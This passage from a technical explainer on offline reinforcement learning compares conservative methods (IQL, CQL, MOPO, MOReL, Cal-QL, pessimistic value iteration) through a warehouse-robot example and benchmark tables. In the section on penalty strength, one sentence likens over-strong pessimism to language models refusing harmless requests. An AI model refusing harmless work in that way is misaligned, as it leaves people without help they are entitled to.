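| 0.5 | 0.608 |
| 0.7 | 0.617 |
| 0.9 | 0.653 |
| 0.99 | 0.760 |
| 0.999 | 0.795 |

The ramp's 0.90 has no effect on any row, because no recorded trip brings it into the sum. IQL then uses V in the targets for earlier states:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

This second step averages over the next states an action may lead to. If IQL took the expectile of the targets directly, an action with one lucky outcome could look good.

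Finally, IQL extracts a policy by weighted copying. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

so better actions count for more, with β setting how much more. If β is 10, each trip through B counts about 7.4 times as much as a trip through A. The robot then takes B on 23% of its trips, and B gets the majority only once β exceeds about 16. IQL's values therefore depend mainly on the support when η is high, but its policy remains tied to the drivers' frequencies.

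### Benchmark scores

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets from 2020. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives totals over several datasets, so only scores within one column are comparable. The table includes conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of untried actions.

| Method | 15 running, hopping and walking datasets (Fujimoto and Gu) | 9 datasets of the same kind (Kostrikov and colleagues) | 6 maze datasets (Kostrikov and colleagues) |
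|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 595.3 | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 764.3 | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| TD3+BC | 979.3 | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| IQL | not tested | 692.4 | 378.0 |

In the mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The data from the larger mazes contain few or no good complete trips, so the learner has to join parts of different trips. TD3+BC scored almost nothing on the two datasets from the largest maze, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. Kostrikov and colleagues set η to 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the other robots.

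Fujimoto and Gu compared each trained policy's worst episode out of ten with its average. Policies trained offline often did far worse in that episode than on average, while policies trained by acting in the environment were fairly steady. This held for every offline method they examined, including their own, and they considered it a reason to doubt such methods in safety-critical uses.

These results date from 2021, but the methods remain in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline, and *Expert or not?* (2025) credits it with good results on a variety of tasks. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes training values with IQL, then extracting the policy either by weighted copying or with a loss like TD3+BC's. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes IQL's values as a way to guide policy learning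 and still gives 0.7 as the typical expectile.

Newer methods have achieved higher scores. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) compares two later support methods, SPOT and SVR, with a new method that also steers the robot towards familiar states. On 15 running, hopping and walking datasets, SPOT averages 78.8, SVR 80.0 and the new method 89.0. On the mazes, SPOT averages 59.9 and the new method 68.6. IQL's 2021 total works out to 63.0 per maze dataset, but the comparison is rough because the two papers ran their tests separately.

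### Deciding what counts as familiar

TD3+BC and IQL work directly with the recorded actions, but BCQ and BEAR need to estimate the behaviour policy, and the estimate can be wrong. A network that predicts the drivers' exits usually gives every exit some probability. Suppose it gives A 95%, B 3.5% and C, the ramp, 1.5%. The ramp's probability relative to A's is then about 0.016, which passes a threshold of 0.01, and the robot takes the ramp because of its 0.90. A threshold of 0.3 would have prevented this, but it would also have excluded B.

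Relative frequency is also a poor measure of evidence. If the log grew to 104,000 trips in the same proportions, it would hold 4,000 trips through B, enough for a precise estimate, but a threshold of 0.3 would still exclude B. In a state that the log visits only once, the single recorded action has a relative probability of 1 and passes any threshold below 1, even if its good result was luck. An engineer would normally choose the threshold by testing several on the robot, but Fujimoto and Gu point out that this defeats the purpose of learning offline.

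The constraint also doesn't guarantee that at least one permitted action is acceptable. Suppose the log comes from trainees who used only two exits, worth −2 and −3. The learner picks the exit worth −2. Waiting at the junction might be worth 0, but if no trainee ever waited there, the rule excludes waiting along with the ramp. An engineer who wants the robot to stop when every familiar option is bad has to add stopping by hand, with a value that doesn't come from the log.

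*Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about BEAR, SPOT and SVR, which may suppress untried actions even when their outcomes are safe. The paper proposes allowing an untried action if it leads to a state that the data covers. This could permit waiting, since the robot stays where it is. But the learner has to predict where each action leads. If it wrongly predicts that the ramp ends at the packing station, a place the log covers well, it will allow the ramp.

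### From familiar actions to unfamiliar states

Even with a perfect list of familiar actions, the robot can end up in unfamiliar places. If drivers independently chose the side aisle on one trip in 26 at each of three junctions in a row, each choice passes a threshold of 0.01. But a robot that takes the side aisle all three times follows a route that the drivers took on only one trip in 17,576. If that route ends somewhere new, the log contains nothing about what to do there.

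BEAR's error bound includes this risk. It depends on a version of the concentrability coefficient, written C, which the paper limits as follows:

$$C(\Pi_\varepsilon)\le C(\pi_\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here f(ε) is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state permitted actions can reach. With γ at 0.99, ε at 0.05 and a rarest state that makes up 1% of the data, the factor in brackets is about 9,400. If that state makes up 0.1%, the factor is about 94,000. Raising ε removes more actions and can keep the robot out of rare states, but it may also remove actions that a good policy needs, a loss that the bound counts in a separate term.

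Constraints on actions also help little once the robot has reached an unfamiliar state, as Jiang and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Their method adds random noise to recorded states during training and rewards actions that lead back to states the data covers densely. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, point out that the dataset contains no rewards for unfamiliar states, so the learner has no information about their values. They lower the value estimates for those states so that the robot prefers to stay in familiar states or return to them.

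## How are untried actions given deliberately low values?

A support constraint keeps the robot off the ramp but leaves the ramp's estimated value at 0.90. Other methods lower the estimate itself, so the robot can compare all three exits and still avoid the ramp. They compute a *conservative value estimate* for each action, which is below the best guess wherever data is scarce, and the robot picks the action with the highest one. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst assumptions consistent with the data.

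### Subtracting more where there is less data

The simplest conservative value is the average recorded reward minus a penalty that shrinks with the number of trips n:

$$L(a)=\hat Q(a)-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The random error in an average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of trips halves the penalty. The constant c sets the degree of caution.

| Exit | Trips | Average reward | Value with c = 0.2 | Value with c = 1 |
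|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | none | lowest possible | lowest possible |

The robot takes B when c is below 0.5 and A when c is above 0.5. For the ramp, the formula divides by zero, so the engineer has to supply the lowest value any exit could have, which is −10 here. The low values also spread backwards to earlier states. With c = 1, the training target for the corridor falls from 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45.

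An engineer can derive c from a desired level of confidence. If rewards lie in an interval of width w, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the true average above L with 95% probability when c is about 1.22w. For rewards between 0 and 1, c is 1.22. But if the robot could also fall in the side aisle, rewards range from −10 to 1 and c rises to about 13.5. That gives A a value of −0.75 and B a value of −5.93. B's value is much lower because four good trips are weak evidence against a rare accident. B would need 76 trips with the same average before the robot preferred it.

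The −10 for the untried ramp is only a placeholder. An exit where the robot fell on all 100 recorded trips would also get −10, the lowest possible value. To tell the two apart, a learner must store the averages and counts as well as L. The difference matters when new evidence arrives. With c = 1, one trip worth 0.90 would raise the ramp's value from −10 to −0.10, but after a hundred falls the same trip would raise the average only to −9.89.

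### Conservative Q-learning

Counting works when the same few exits come up again and again. It fails for a robot that steers by camera, because no two images are identical and nearly every count is zero or one. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, usually called CQL, that needs no counts. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes values down for actions the learner might choose and up for recorded actions:

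$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here T is the ordinary training target, μ gives the probabilities of the actions to push down, and α sets the strength of the push. To see the effect, take a single state and store a separate value for each action. Action a then contributes

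$$\alpha\big(\mu(a)-\pi_\beta(a)\big)Q(a)+\tfrac12\,\pi_\beta(a)\big(Q(a)-T(a)\big)^2$$

to the loss. At the minimum the slope with respect to Q(a) is zero, so α(μ − π_β) + π_β(Q − T) = 0. Solving for Q gives

$$Q(a)=T(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

The deduction is large for actions that μ favours but the drivers rarely took. These are the values at the junction when α = 0.1 and μ is divided equally between A and B.

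| Exit | μ | Drivers' frequency | Ordinary value | Change | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.962 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.80 | −1.20 | −0.40 |

If μ gives the ramp any probability, the ramp adds αμ(C)Q(C) to the loss, and no recorded trip adds a squared error that would keep Q(C) from falling. The loss keeps falling as Q(C) falls, so no finite value of Q(C) minimizes it. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by assuming that the data contains every action in every recorded state. In a neural network, the exits share parameters, so lowering Q(C) also changes Q(A) and Q(B), whose squared errors usually stop the fall. Where it stops depends on the network and the length of training, not on how dangerous the ramp is.

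The method can also leave individual values too high, as it does slightly for A. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on the value of the whole policy under evaluation, μ. If α is large enough to outweigh chance errors in the log, the estimated value of μ is no higher than its true value. A robot that took A and B equally often would be worth 0.70 by the ordinary estimates and 0.12 by the conservative ones. For the drivers' own policy, the changes cancel out and both estimates are 0.61. A simpler version of the loss drops the upward push on recorded actions. With a large enough α, it puts every value below the truth, but lower than necessary. At the junction, it gives 0.55 for A and −0.50 for B.

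During training, CQL keeps recomputing μ so that it favours actions with high current values. μ is usually proportional to exp(Q). With the original estimates of 0.60 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.90 for the ramp, A gets 28% of the downward push, B gets 34%, and the ramp, which an ordinary learner would pick by mistake, gets the most at 38%.

Like BCQ's threshold, CQL's penalty depends on relative frequency and not on the number of trips. With 104,000 trips in the same proportions, an α of 0.1 would still give 0.65 for A and −0.40 for B. The count-based formula with c = 1 would give 0.60 and 0.78, and would pick B. The theory does allow a smaller α as data accumulates, but someone has to reduce it. Kumar and colleagues also show that the method in effect charges the learner for

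$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

which is 0.04 for "always A", 25 for "always B" and infinite for the ramp. This is close to a constraint that ties the learner to the drivers' frequencies, although CQL never estimates the drivers' policy.

To test whether the values are conservative, the paper took the predicted value of each trained policy and subtracted the return it achieved on Hopper, the one-legged robot. A positive result is an overestimate. The "medium" data comes from a half-trained policy.

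| Hopper data | CQL | Downward push only | BEAR (a support constraint) | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +66 | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +4 | +885,000 |

Only the two conservative methods underestimated values. In a further test on expert data, BEAR's value network gave the best of several random actions a higher value than the recorded ones. The gap grew during training, and BEAR's policy eventually got worse. The constraint had kept those actions out of the training targets, but the network still overestimated their values. CQL's network generally gave random actions lower values than the recorded ones.

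CQL's advantage was largest on data that mixed behavior of very different quality. On a walking-robot dataset that combined random and expert behavior, CQL scored 91.1, while cloning scored 0.7 and the best of the other methods scored 2.7.

### Penalties from a learned model of the world

CQL lowers values directly. Another approach is to learn a *model of the world*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train the policy on trips simulated with that model. The learner can then plan routes that no driver took, but it can also exploit the model's errors, such as a wrong prediction of where the ramp ends.

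*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) handles this with a cut-off. It trains four networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and the data in a different order. If any two networks predict next states further apart than a threshold, the method treats the action as unknown. In the imagined world, an unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the robot can never leave and where it keeps receiving a large negative reward. For example, if one network predicted that the robot would end up at the top of the ramp and another predicted the bottom, taking the ramp would lead to HALT.

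The HALT state doesn't correspond to anything in the warehouse. An action leads there when the model's prediction for it can't be relied on, though Kidambi and colleagues point out that the model may be accurate for some actions marked as unknown. Without the HALT state, policies often improved at first and then deteriorated after a few hundred rounds of training. With it, they improved steadily, and the return in the model never rose much above the real return.

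Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gradual penalty instead. They subtract an estimate u of the model's error from each imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If u is at least as large as the true error everywhere, and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real return. In theory, λ is γr_max/(1 − γ) when u measures how much of the next state's probability the model misplaces. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, λ is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly as much as the best possible reward for that step. In practice, Yu and colleagues take u from the spread that the networks predict, which they say has no theoretical guarantee, and let the user choose λ.

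One argument for a gradual penalty is that it lets the robot take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. This helps when the robot is crossing an unfamiliar stretch of floor, but less on a ramp where one step is enough to make it fall. The penalty on the ramp must exceed 0.10 for the robot to choose exit B, and it may be smaller than that if the networks' predictions are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low.

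A test by Yu and colleagues clearly showed the potential gain from untried actions. They recorded a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, then changed the rewards to encourage jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO scored 4,017, the same method without the penalty scored 2,971, and the best support-constrained method scored 1,070. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and only 14 for the method without the penalty.

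The penalty can worsen performance when the data already contains excellent behaviour. On Hopper data that combined medium and expert play, cloning scored 111.9, the unpenalised method 56.0 and MOPO 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance present in the data. MOReL, which also uses a learned model, scored 108.7 on the same Hopper data, so using a learned model does not by itself explain the low scores.

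The penalty may also measure more than a lack of data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, from randomness in the world, and describes the penalty in methods like MOPO as typically a measure of the first. But Yu and colleagues designed their u to capture both. Even if a thousand trips down a wet aisle have shown how often wheels slip, the aisle could receive the same penalty as a ramp nobody has used. The rewards already include the average effect of slipping, so an extra deduction for it adds caution without making up for any missing data.

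Researchers still use both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to real robots and penalises steps with high epistemic uncertainty, so that the policy can still move cautiously beyond recorded behaviour. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cut-off like MOReL's but simply ends the imagined trip, with a reward of zero from then on. That is pessimistic when the rest of the trip is worth more than zero. If the robot is penalised for every second of delay, however, ending the trip avoids further penalties, and the learner might seek out unknown actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which mainly concerns learning from wrong rewards, analyses MOReL and MOPO as two forms of the same idea.

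### Disagreement among value networks

Disagreement between value networks can also lower values, without any model of the world. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) object that other methods keep the learner away from all untried actions, however predictable their values are. For example, if drivers steered at 10 and at 14 degrees with almost the same result, 12 degrees is probably fine. The researchers train N value networks and use the lowest estimate, both in the training targets and when choosing actions. Training on recorded data makes the networks' estimates similar for recorded actions, but the estimates can differ more for other actions, putting the lowest one further below the average.

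If the estimates are spread around a mean m with standard deviation σ, their minimum is on average about m − kσ, where k is about 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.5 for 10 and 3.0 for 500. Picking the lowest estimate biases the value downward, just as picking the highest of ten noisy estimates biases it upward. If ten networks give the ramp a mean of 0.90 with a spread of 0.50, its conservative value is about 0.13. Exit B, with a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.05, has a conservative value of about 0.72.

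If the networks also agreed about the ramp to within 0.05, its value would be about 0.82 and the robot would drive up it. They may well agree, since they have the same design and were trained on the same trips. An and colleagues found this problem near recorded actions. As the networks' values there came to rise and fall in the same directions, the penalty on nearby untried actions weakened and the learned policies got worse. On the medium Hopper data, they needed 500 networks for stable learning, which is consistent with the huge overestimates that Kumar and colleagues measured with 20. Adding a training term that makes the networks' slopes differ cut the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth.

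*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats that the plain method often needs a large ensemble and that diversity improves its uncertainty estimates. Diversity makes the networks less likely to agree by accident, but their disagreement still does not measure harm. They could disagree about whether an untried shortcut is worth 5 or 10, and the method would lower the shortcut's value for that reason alone. The same technique can lower a reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses from a language model.

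### What pessimism guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a general analysis that explains why subtraction helps. They assume an error allowance Γ, large enough that every estimate lies within Γ of the truth. The penalty c/√n is one example. The learner subtracts Γ from each estimate and takes the action â with the highest result, L. For any other action a,

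$$Q(\hat a)\;\ge\;L(\hat a)\;\ge\;L(a)\;\ge\;Q(a)-2\Gamma(a)$$

The first step holds because L is never above the true value, and the second because the learner chose the action with the highest L. The third holds because the estimate for a can be too low by at most Γ(a), and the learner subtracts another Γ(a) from it. The learner's choice is therefore worse than any other action by at most twice that action's allowance.

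Without the subtraction, the same argument bounds the loss by Γ(a) + Γ(â), where Γ(â) is the allowance for the action the learner chose. This second term can be large, since picking the highest estimate favours actions with large errors. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss *spurious correlation*, because the choice and the error come from the same data.

Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, applies the subtraction to tasks of H steps. It starts at the last step, computes conservative values there, uses those as targets for the step before, subtracts again, and continues back to the start. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the allowances cover all the errors at once, and then

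$$V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The left side is the gap between the best policy and the learned one. The right side adds up the allowances along the route the best policy would take. The bound does not depend on how well the data covers any other route.

This is why theorists distinguish between covering a single policy and covering every policy. The concentrability coefficient at the junction is 1.04 for "always A", 26 for "always B" and infinite for the ramp. A theory that needs a finite coefficient for every policy doesn't apply to this log. Jin and colleagues write that earlier work on learning policies often assumed this kind of coverage, and that the assumption often fails in practice. With pessimism, if B is the best exit, only its coefficient of 26 matters, and the learner doesn't have to be told in advance that B is best.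 If the log covers the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trips.

The analysis also replaces counts with features, which means that not all untried actions need the same penalty. If the value of an action is a weighted sum of known features φ, the allowance is

$$\Gamma=\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

where Λ summarises the features of the recorded actions and β scales the result. Take a robot with 99 trips at 1 metre per second and a value exactly proportional to speed. With the usual setting, Λ is 100, so the allowance is 0.1β at that speed and only 0.2β at 2 metres per second, which nobody has tried. A count-based rule would give the untried speed the lowest possible value. The smaller allowance is correct only if the value really is proportional to speed, and a robot that tips over in corners above 1.8 metres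 per second breaks that assumption.

Jin and colleagues call their method *minimax optimal*, with qualifications. For any offline learner, they construct a problem and a dataset on which the learner's expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the sum of these allowances, leaving out the scale β. So no other method can promise a generally better bound of this kind, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. This result concerns worst cases, and an optimistic learner may do better on a particular log, as Xiao and colleagues found for data that cover only bad actions well.

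### When the best policy lies outside the data

If the ramp is a shortcut worth +1, it is the best exit, and the bound becomes useless because the allowance for the ramp has to cover everything from −10 to 1, and twice that allowance is more than the robot could ever lose. The inequality for actions still holds for A and B, so the learner does nearly as well as the best exit the log covers. Kidambi and colleagues prove a similar result for MOReL: with enough data, it does at least about as well as the policy that produced the data.

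They also prove that some loss is unavoidable. They construct tasks in which the best policy spends a small share ε of its time, weighted by the discount, on actions missing from the data. Whatever method it uses, an offline learner then loses at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With a discount of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1%, that is about 0.54 R_max. MOReL's own guarantee in the same situation, with unlimited data, allows a loss of up to 20 R_max. The two formulas agree except for a logarithm and constant factors, but the gap between 0.54 and 20 shows how little such agreement may tell an engineer about a particular robot.

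Neither bound helps the robot decide whether the best policy is in the data, and pessimism gives the ramp a low value whether it is a shortcut or a hazard. Jin and colleagues describe the learned policy as a "best effort" given the dataset, which for the trainees' log is still a bad exit because the log contains only bad exits.

Steier recommends estimating coverage before deploying a learned policy. If coverage is poor, Steier would report a range for the policy's value instead of a single number, and hold the policy back until more data is available. For a policy that uses the ramp, the range would run from −10 to 1, which at least shows how uncertain the value is.

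### How strong should the penalty be?

The theorems give formulas for the strength of the penalty, but these include quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the error of a learned model, so experimenters treat the strength as a setting. Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically during training on robot tasks and used fixed values for Atari games. In MOReL the setting is the threshold for disagreement, in MOPO it is λ, and in the method of An and colleagues it is mainly the number of networks. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if u understates the model's error and a smaller one if u overstates it, but finding out which is true normally requires collecting new data.

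An engineer who can't run trials can still hide part of the log during training and check whether the conservative values lie below the rewards in the hidden part. This tests the penalties on A and B but not the penalty on the ramp, because the hidden part contains no ramp trips either. The penalty for an untried action has to be based on information from outside the log, such as how bad the worst accident could be or reasons to think that similar slopes behave alike.

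Starting with a very strong penalty can be harmful. In a variation of the example, the 100 trips through exit A averaged −0.50, because boxes often get damaged there, while the four trips through B still averaged 0.80. With the count-based formula, the robot prefers A once c exceeds 3.25. At 13.5, the value that allows for a fall, A is worth −1.85 and B −5.93. The robot then keeps damaging boxes because it has much more evidence about A than about B. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely a fall in the side aisle is, but the formula's penalty depends only on the number of trips in the log. In language models, the corresponding fault is refusing harmless requests.

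Very low values cause another problem if the robot later goes on learning by trial. Suppose CQL has lowered a good route worth 5 to −20, and the robot tries a poor route and gets −5. The poor route now looks much better than the good one, so the robot switches to it and may lose what it learned offline. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with *calibrated Q-learning*, or Cal-QL. It changes one term of CQL's loss, so that the downward push applies to

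$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\pi_\beta}(s)\big)$$

instead of Q(s,a). The second quantity is the value of the behaviour policy, which one can estimate from the returns in the log. Once the value of an action has fallen to that level, pushing it further down no longer reduces the loss, and the push stops.

At the junction, the drivers' policy has a value of 0.61. With the same α and μ as before, A keeps its value of 0.65, and B stops at 0.61 instead of falling to −0.40. If μ includes the ramp, the ramp's value also stops at about 0.61, whereas under CQL it had no finite value. The robot still chooses A, and all its values are now on a realistic scale, which helps a learner that can safely experiment. But 0.61 is the drivers' average, so it gives the robot no more reason to avoid the ramp than to avoid the side aisle. If the robot is allowed to explore, the ramp is an obvious exit to try because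 its estimated value is only 0.04 below the best one, but its true value is −10.

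## Does staying within safe data make a learner safe?

Support constraints and conservative value estimates both keep a robot close to what its log contains. If every recorded trip was safe, either one should keep the robot safe. Two papers tested this idea on many of the same simulated tasks and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on wrong rewards, and concluded that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" when the data is safe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed the violations from the data for 17 tasks, and a leading method for safe offline learning then exceeded the safety limit on all 17.

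### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts from a puzzling result on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The researchers replaced the rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained agents with several methods. One was ATAC, a pessimistic method that judges a policy by the least favourable value function that still roughly fits the data. The table gives ATAC's scores, measured with the true rewards.

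| Data | Policy that made the data | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, half-trained and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, agents with wrong rewards scored about twice as high as the policy that made the data, and higher than the agent with the correct rewards. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 possible steps, compared with an average of 457 in the data. None of the wrong rewards encouraged them to stay upright.

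The paper's explanation is that pessimism acts as a constraint to remain in the data. Write μ for the distribution of recorded states and actions, and r̃ for the reward in the data, right or wrong. The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\mathbf 1\{\mu(s,a)=0\}$$

Here c equals 1 for every action outside the support, so the constraint allows only policies that never take such actions. The learner's code does not include this constraint.

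The proof considers all reward functions that agree with r̃ on recorded actions but can be very low elsewhere. A pessimistic learner chooses its policy for the worst of these, so under each of them it does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers. One of these functions is r̃ − λc, which deducts a large amount λ for each action outside the data. A policy that stays in the data has nothing deducted, and the learned policy must do nearly as well even after its deductions. If a task has 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, leaving the data can raise the total reward by at most 40. With λ at 400, the learned policy can then leave the data on at most about a tenth of its trips, plus an error that shrinks as the data grows.

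This tendency, called a *survival instinct*, differs from copying because it covers whole trips. A learner that copies chooses a familiar action at each step, but if a supervisor cut some recorded trips short, familiar actions can lead to a place where the record stops.

The proof covers ATAC, MOReL, MOPO and several other methods, but the paper has no proof for implicit or conservative Q-learning. In the experiments, conservative Q-learning often failed when trained with wrong rewards. On data from a half-trained walking robot, its score fell from 81.4 with the true rewards to 2.0 when every reward was set to zero.

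### What the end of a recording reveals

Staying in the data helps only if the policies that stay there are good ones. The paper calls this property *positive data bias*. Let r be the true reward and π* the best policy. The data has a positive bias of 1/ε if

$$\max_{\tilde r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[V^{\pi^*}_r-V^{\pi}_r\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon+O(\delta)$$

for every δ ≥ 0. The set Π(δ) contains the policies that come within δ of solving the constrained problem for the wrong reward r̃. The left side is therefore the largest true loss that a wrong reward can cause while the learner stays in the data.

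At the warehouse junction, a robot that stays within the log can do no worse than take exit A (worth 0.60) instead of exit B (worth 0.80). It therefore loses at most 0.20 whatever the reward labels are, so the bias is 1/0.20 = 5. If drivers had also used an exit worth −3, wrong reward labels could lead the robot to take that exit and lose 3.80, and the bias would be only about 0.26.

Data from an optimal policy has infinite bias, because the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally. But poor data can also have a strong bias, as in the paper's small grid world. A robot has 20 steps to reach a key. It earns 1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other moves. The dataset contains 100 identical trips to the key and 400 identical trips into the lava, and recording stops when the robot touches the lava. A cloner that picks the most common action goes into the lava and earns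 −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration earns 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true rewards or any of the three kinds of wrong reward.

The lava trips end early, so the data contains no action that starts from the lava. Pessimistic value iteration gives a state with no recorded actions the lowest possible value, while a robot that reaches the key can stay there until the end. This is why the method avoids the lava. If the researchers had cut short the trips to the key instead of the lava trips, the same method would have gone into the lava when the rewards were all zero.

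The Hopper data is similar because each recorded trip ends when the robot falls. Longer trips earned more, a pattern the paper calls *length bias*. In the half-cheetah data, every trip lasts 1,000 steps, so a learner can stay in the data by running well or badly. With the wrong rewards, ATAC scored below both the original policies and cloning there. On the varied Hopper data, the effect was weaker because there were more ways to keep going. Scores with wrong rewards stayed above cloning but fell far short of the 101.5 reached with the true ones. Varied data, which researchers usually recommend collecting, can therefore make a learner more dependent on correct rewards.

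Some information about good behaviour also entered the experiments in other ways. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper data, because a robot can otherwise stay within the data by falling over. With the true rewards, the deletion made little difference to ATAC, which scored 88.1 without the falls and 84.8 with them. The researchers also set the strength of pessimism for each dataset and type of reward by running trial agents and comparing their true scores.

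Bias in the data can also work against the developer. The paper warns that offline methods can pick up social biases from a dataset, and that relabelling the rewards doesn't easily remove them.

### Deleting the violations

The theorem implies that if the data covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the data's support, a sufficiently pessimistic learner visits only safe states with high probability. The people or programs that made the data may have acted unsafely, as long as an engineer deletes the unsafe parts afterwards.

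The researchers tested this on 16 datasets from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot or car presses buttons, reaches goals, pushes a box or drives in circles. They deleted every recorded step with a non-zero cost, then trained ATAC and a related method, PSPI, on the rest. ATAC met the safety limit on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best existing safe method for each task, trained on the full data with its violations and costs, met the limit on 7.

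The four circle tasks were the main exception. ATAC's costs there were 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit, and PSPI's were similar. The authors suspect that these datasets are hard to learn from, because other methods also struggled. But on one of the four, the best existing method kept its cost to 0.69 of the limit, so a learner with access to the violations could find a safe policy there. ATAC and PSPI also went well over the limit on one of the goal tasks.

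The limit was a total cost of 34.29 per episode. If each step in a forbidden area adds 1, a robot could take 34 such steps and still pass. The researchers again chose the strength of pessimism by running agents, this time preferring those that stayed within the limit.

### Safe states that lead to accidents

Xue and colleagues argue that safe data can include dangerous states in which no rule has yet been broken. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 60 centimetres from a shelf in an aisle too narrow to turn in, it has broken no rule, but even with full braking it will hit the shelf in about 0.4 seconds, at 1.3 metres per second. This is an *infeasible state*, one in which the robot has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one.

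A log can contain many such states without an accident. A supervisor might grab the robot just before each collision, so the last recorded state of each trip has a cost of zero. A learner that counts costs will then treat the fast approach to the shelf as safe.

To identify infeasible states, let h(s) be 1 if state s breaks a rule and −1 if it doesn't. The *feasibility value* of a state is the worst h on the safest route from it:

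$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t)$$

It is positive if every policy leads to a violation. A learner can estimate it from single steps with the recursion

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

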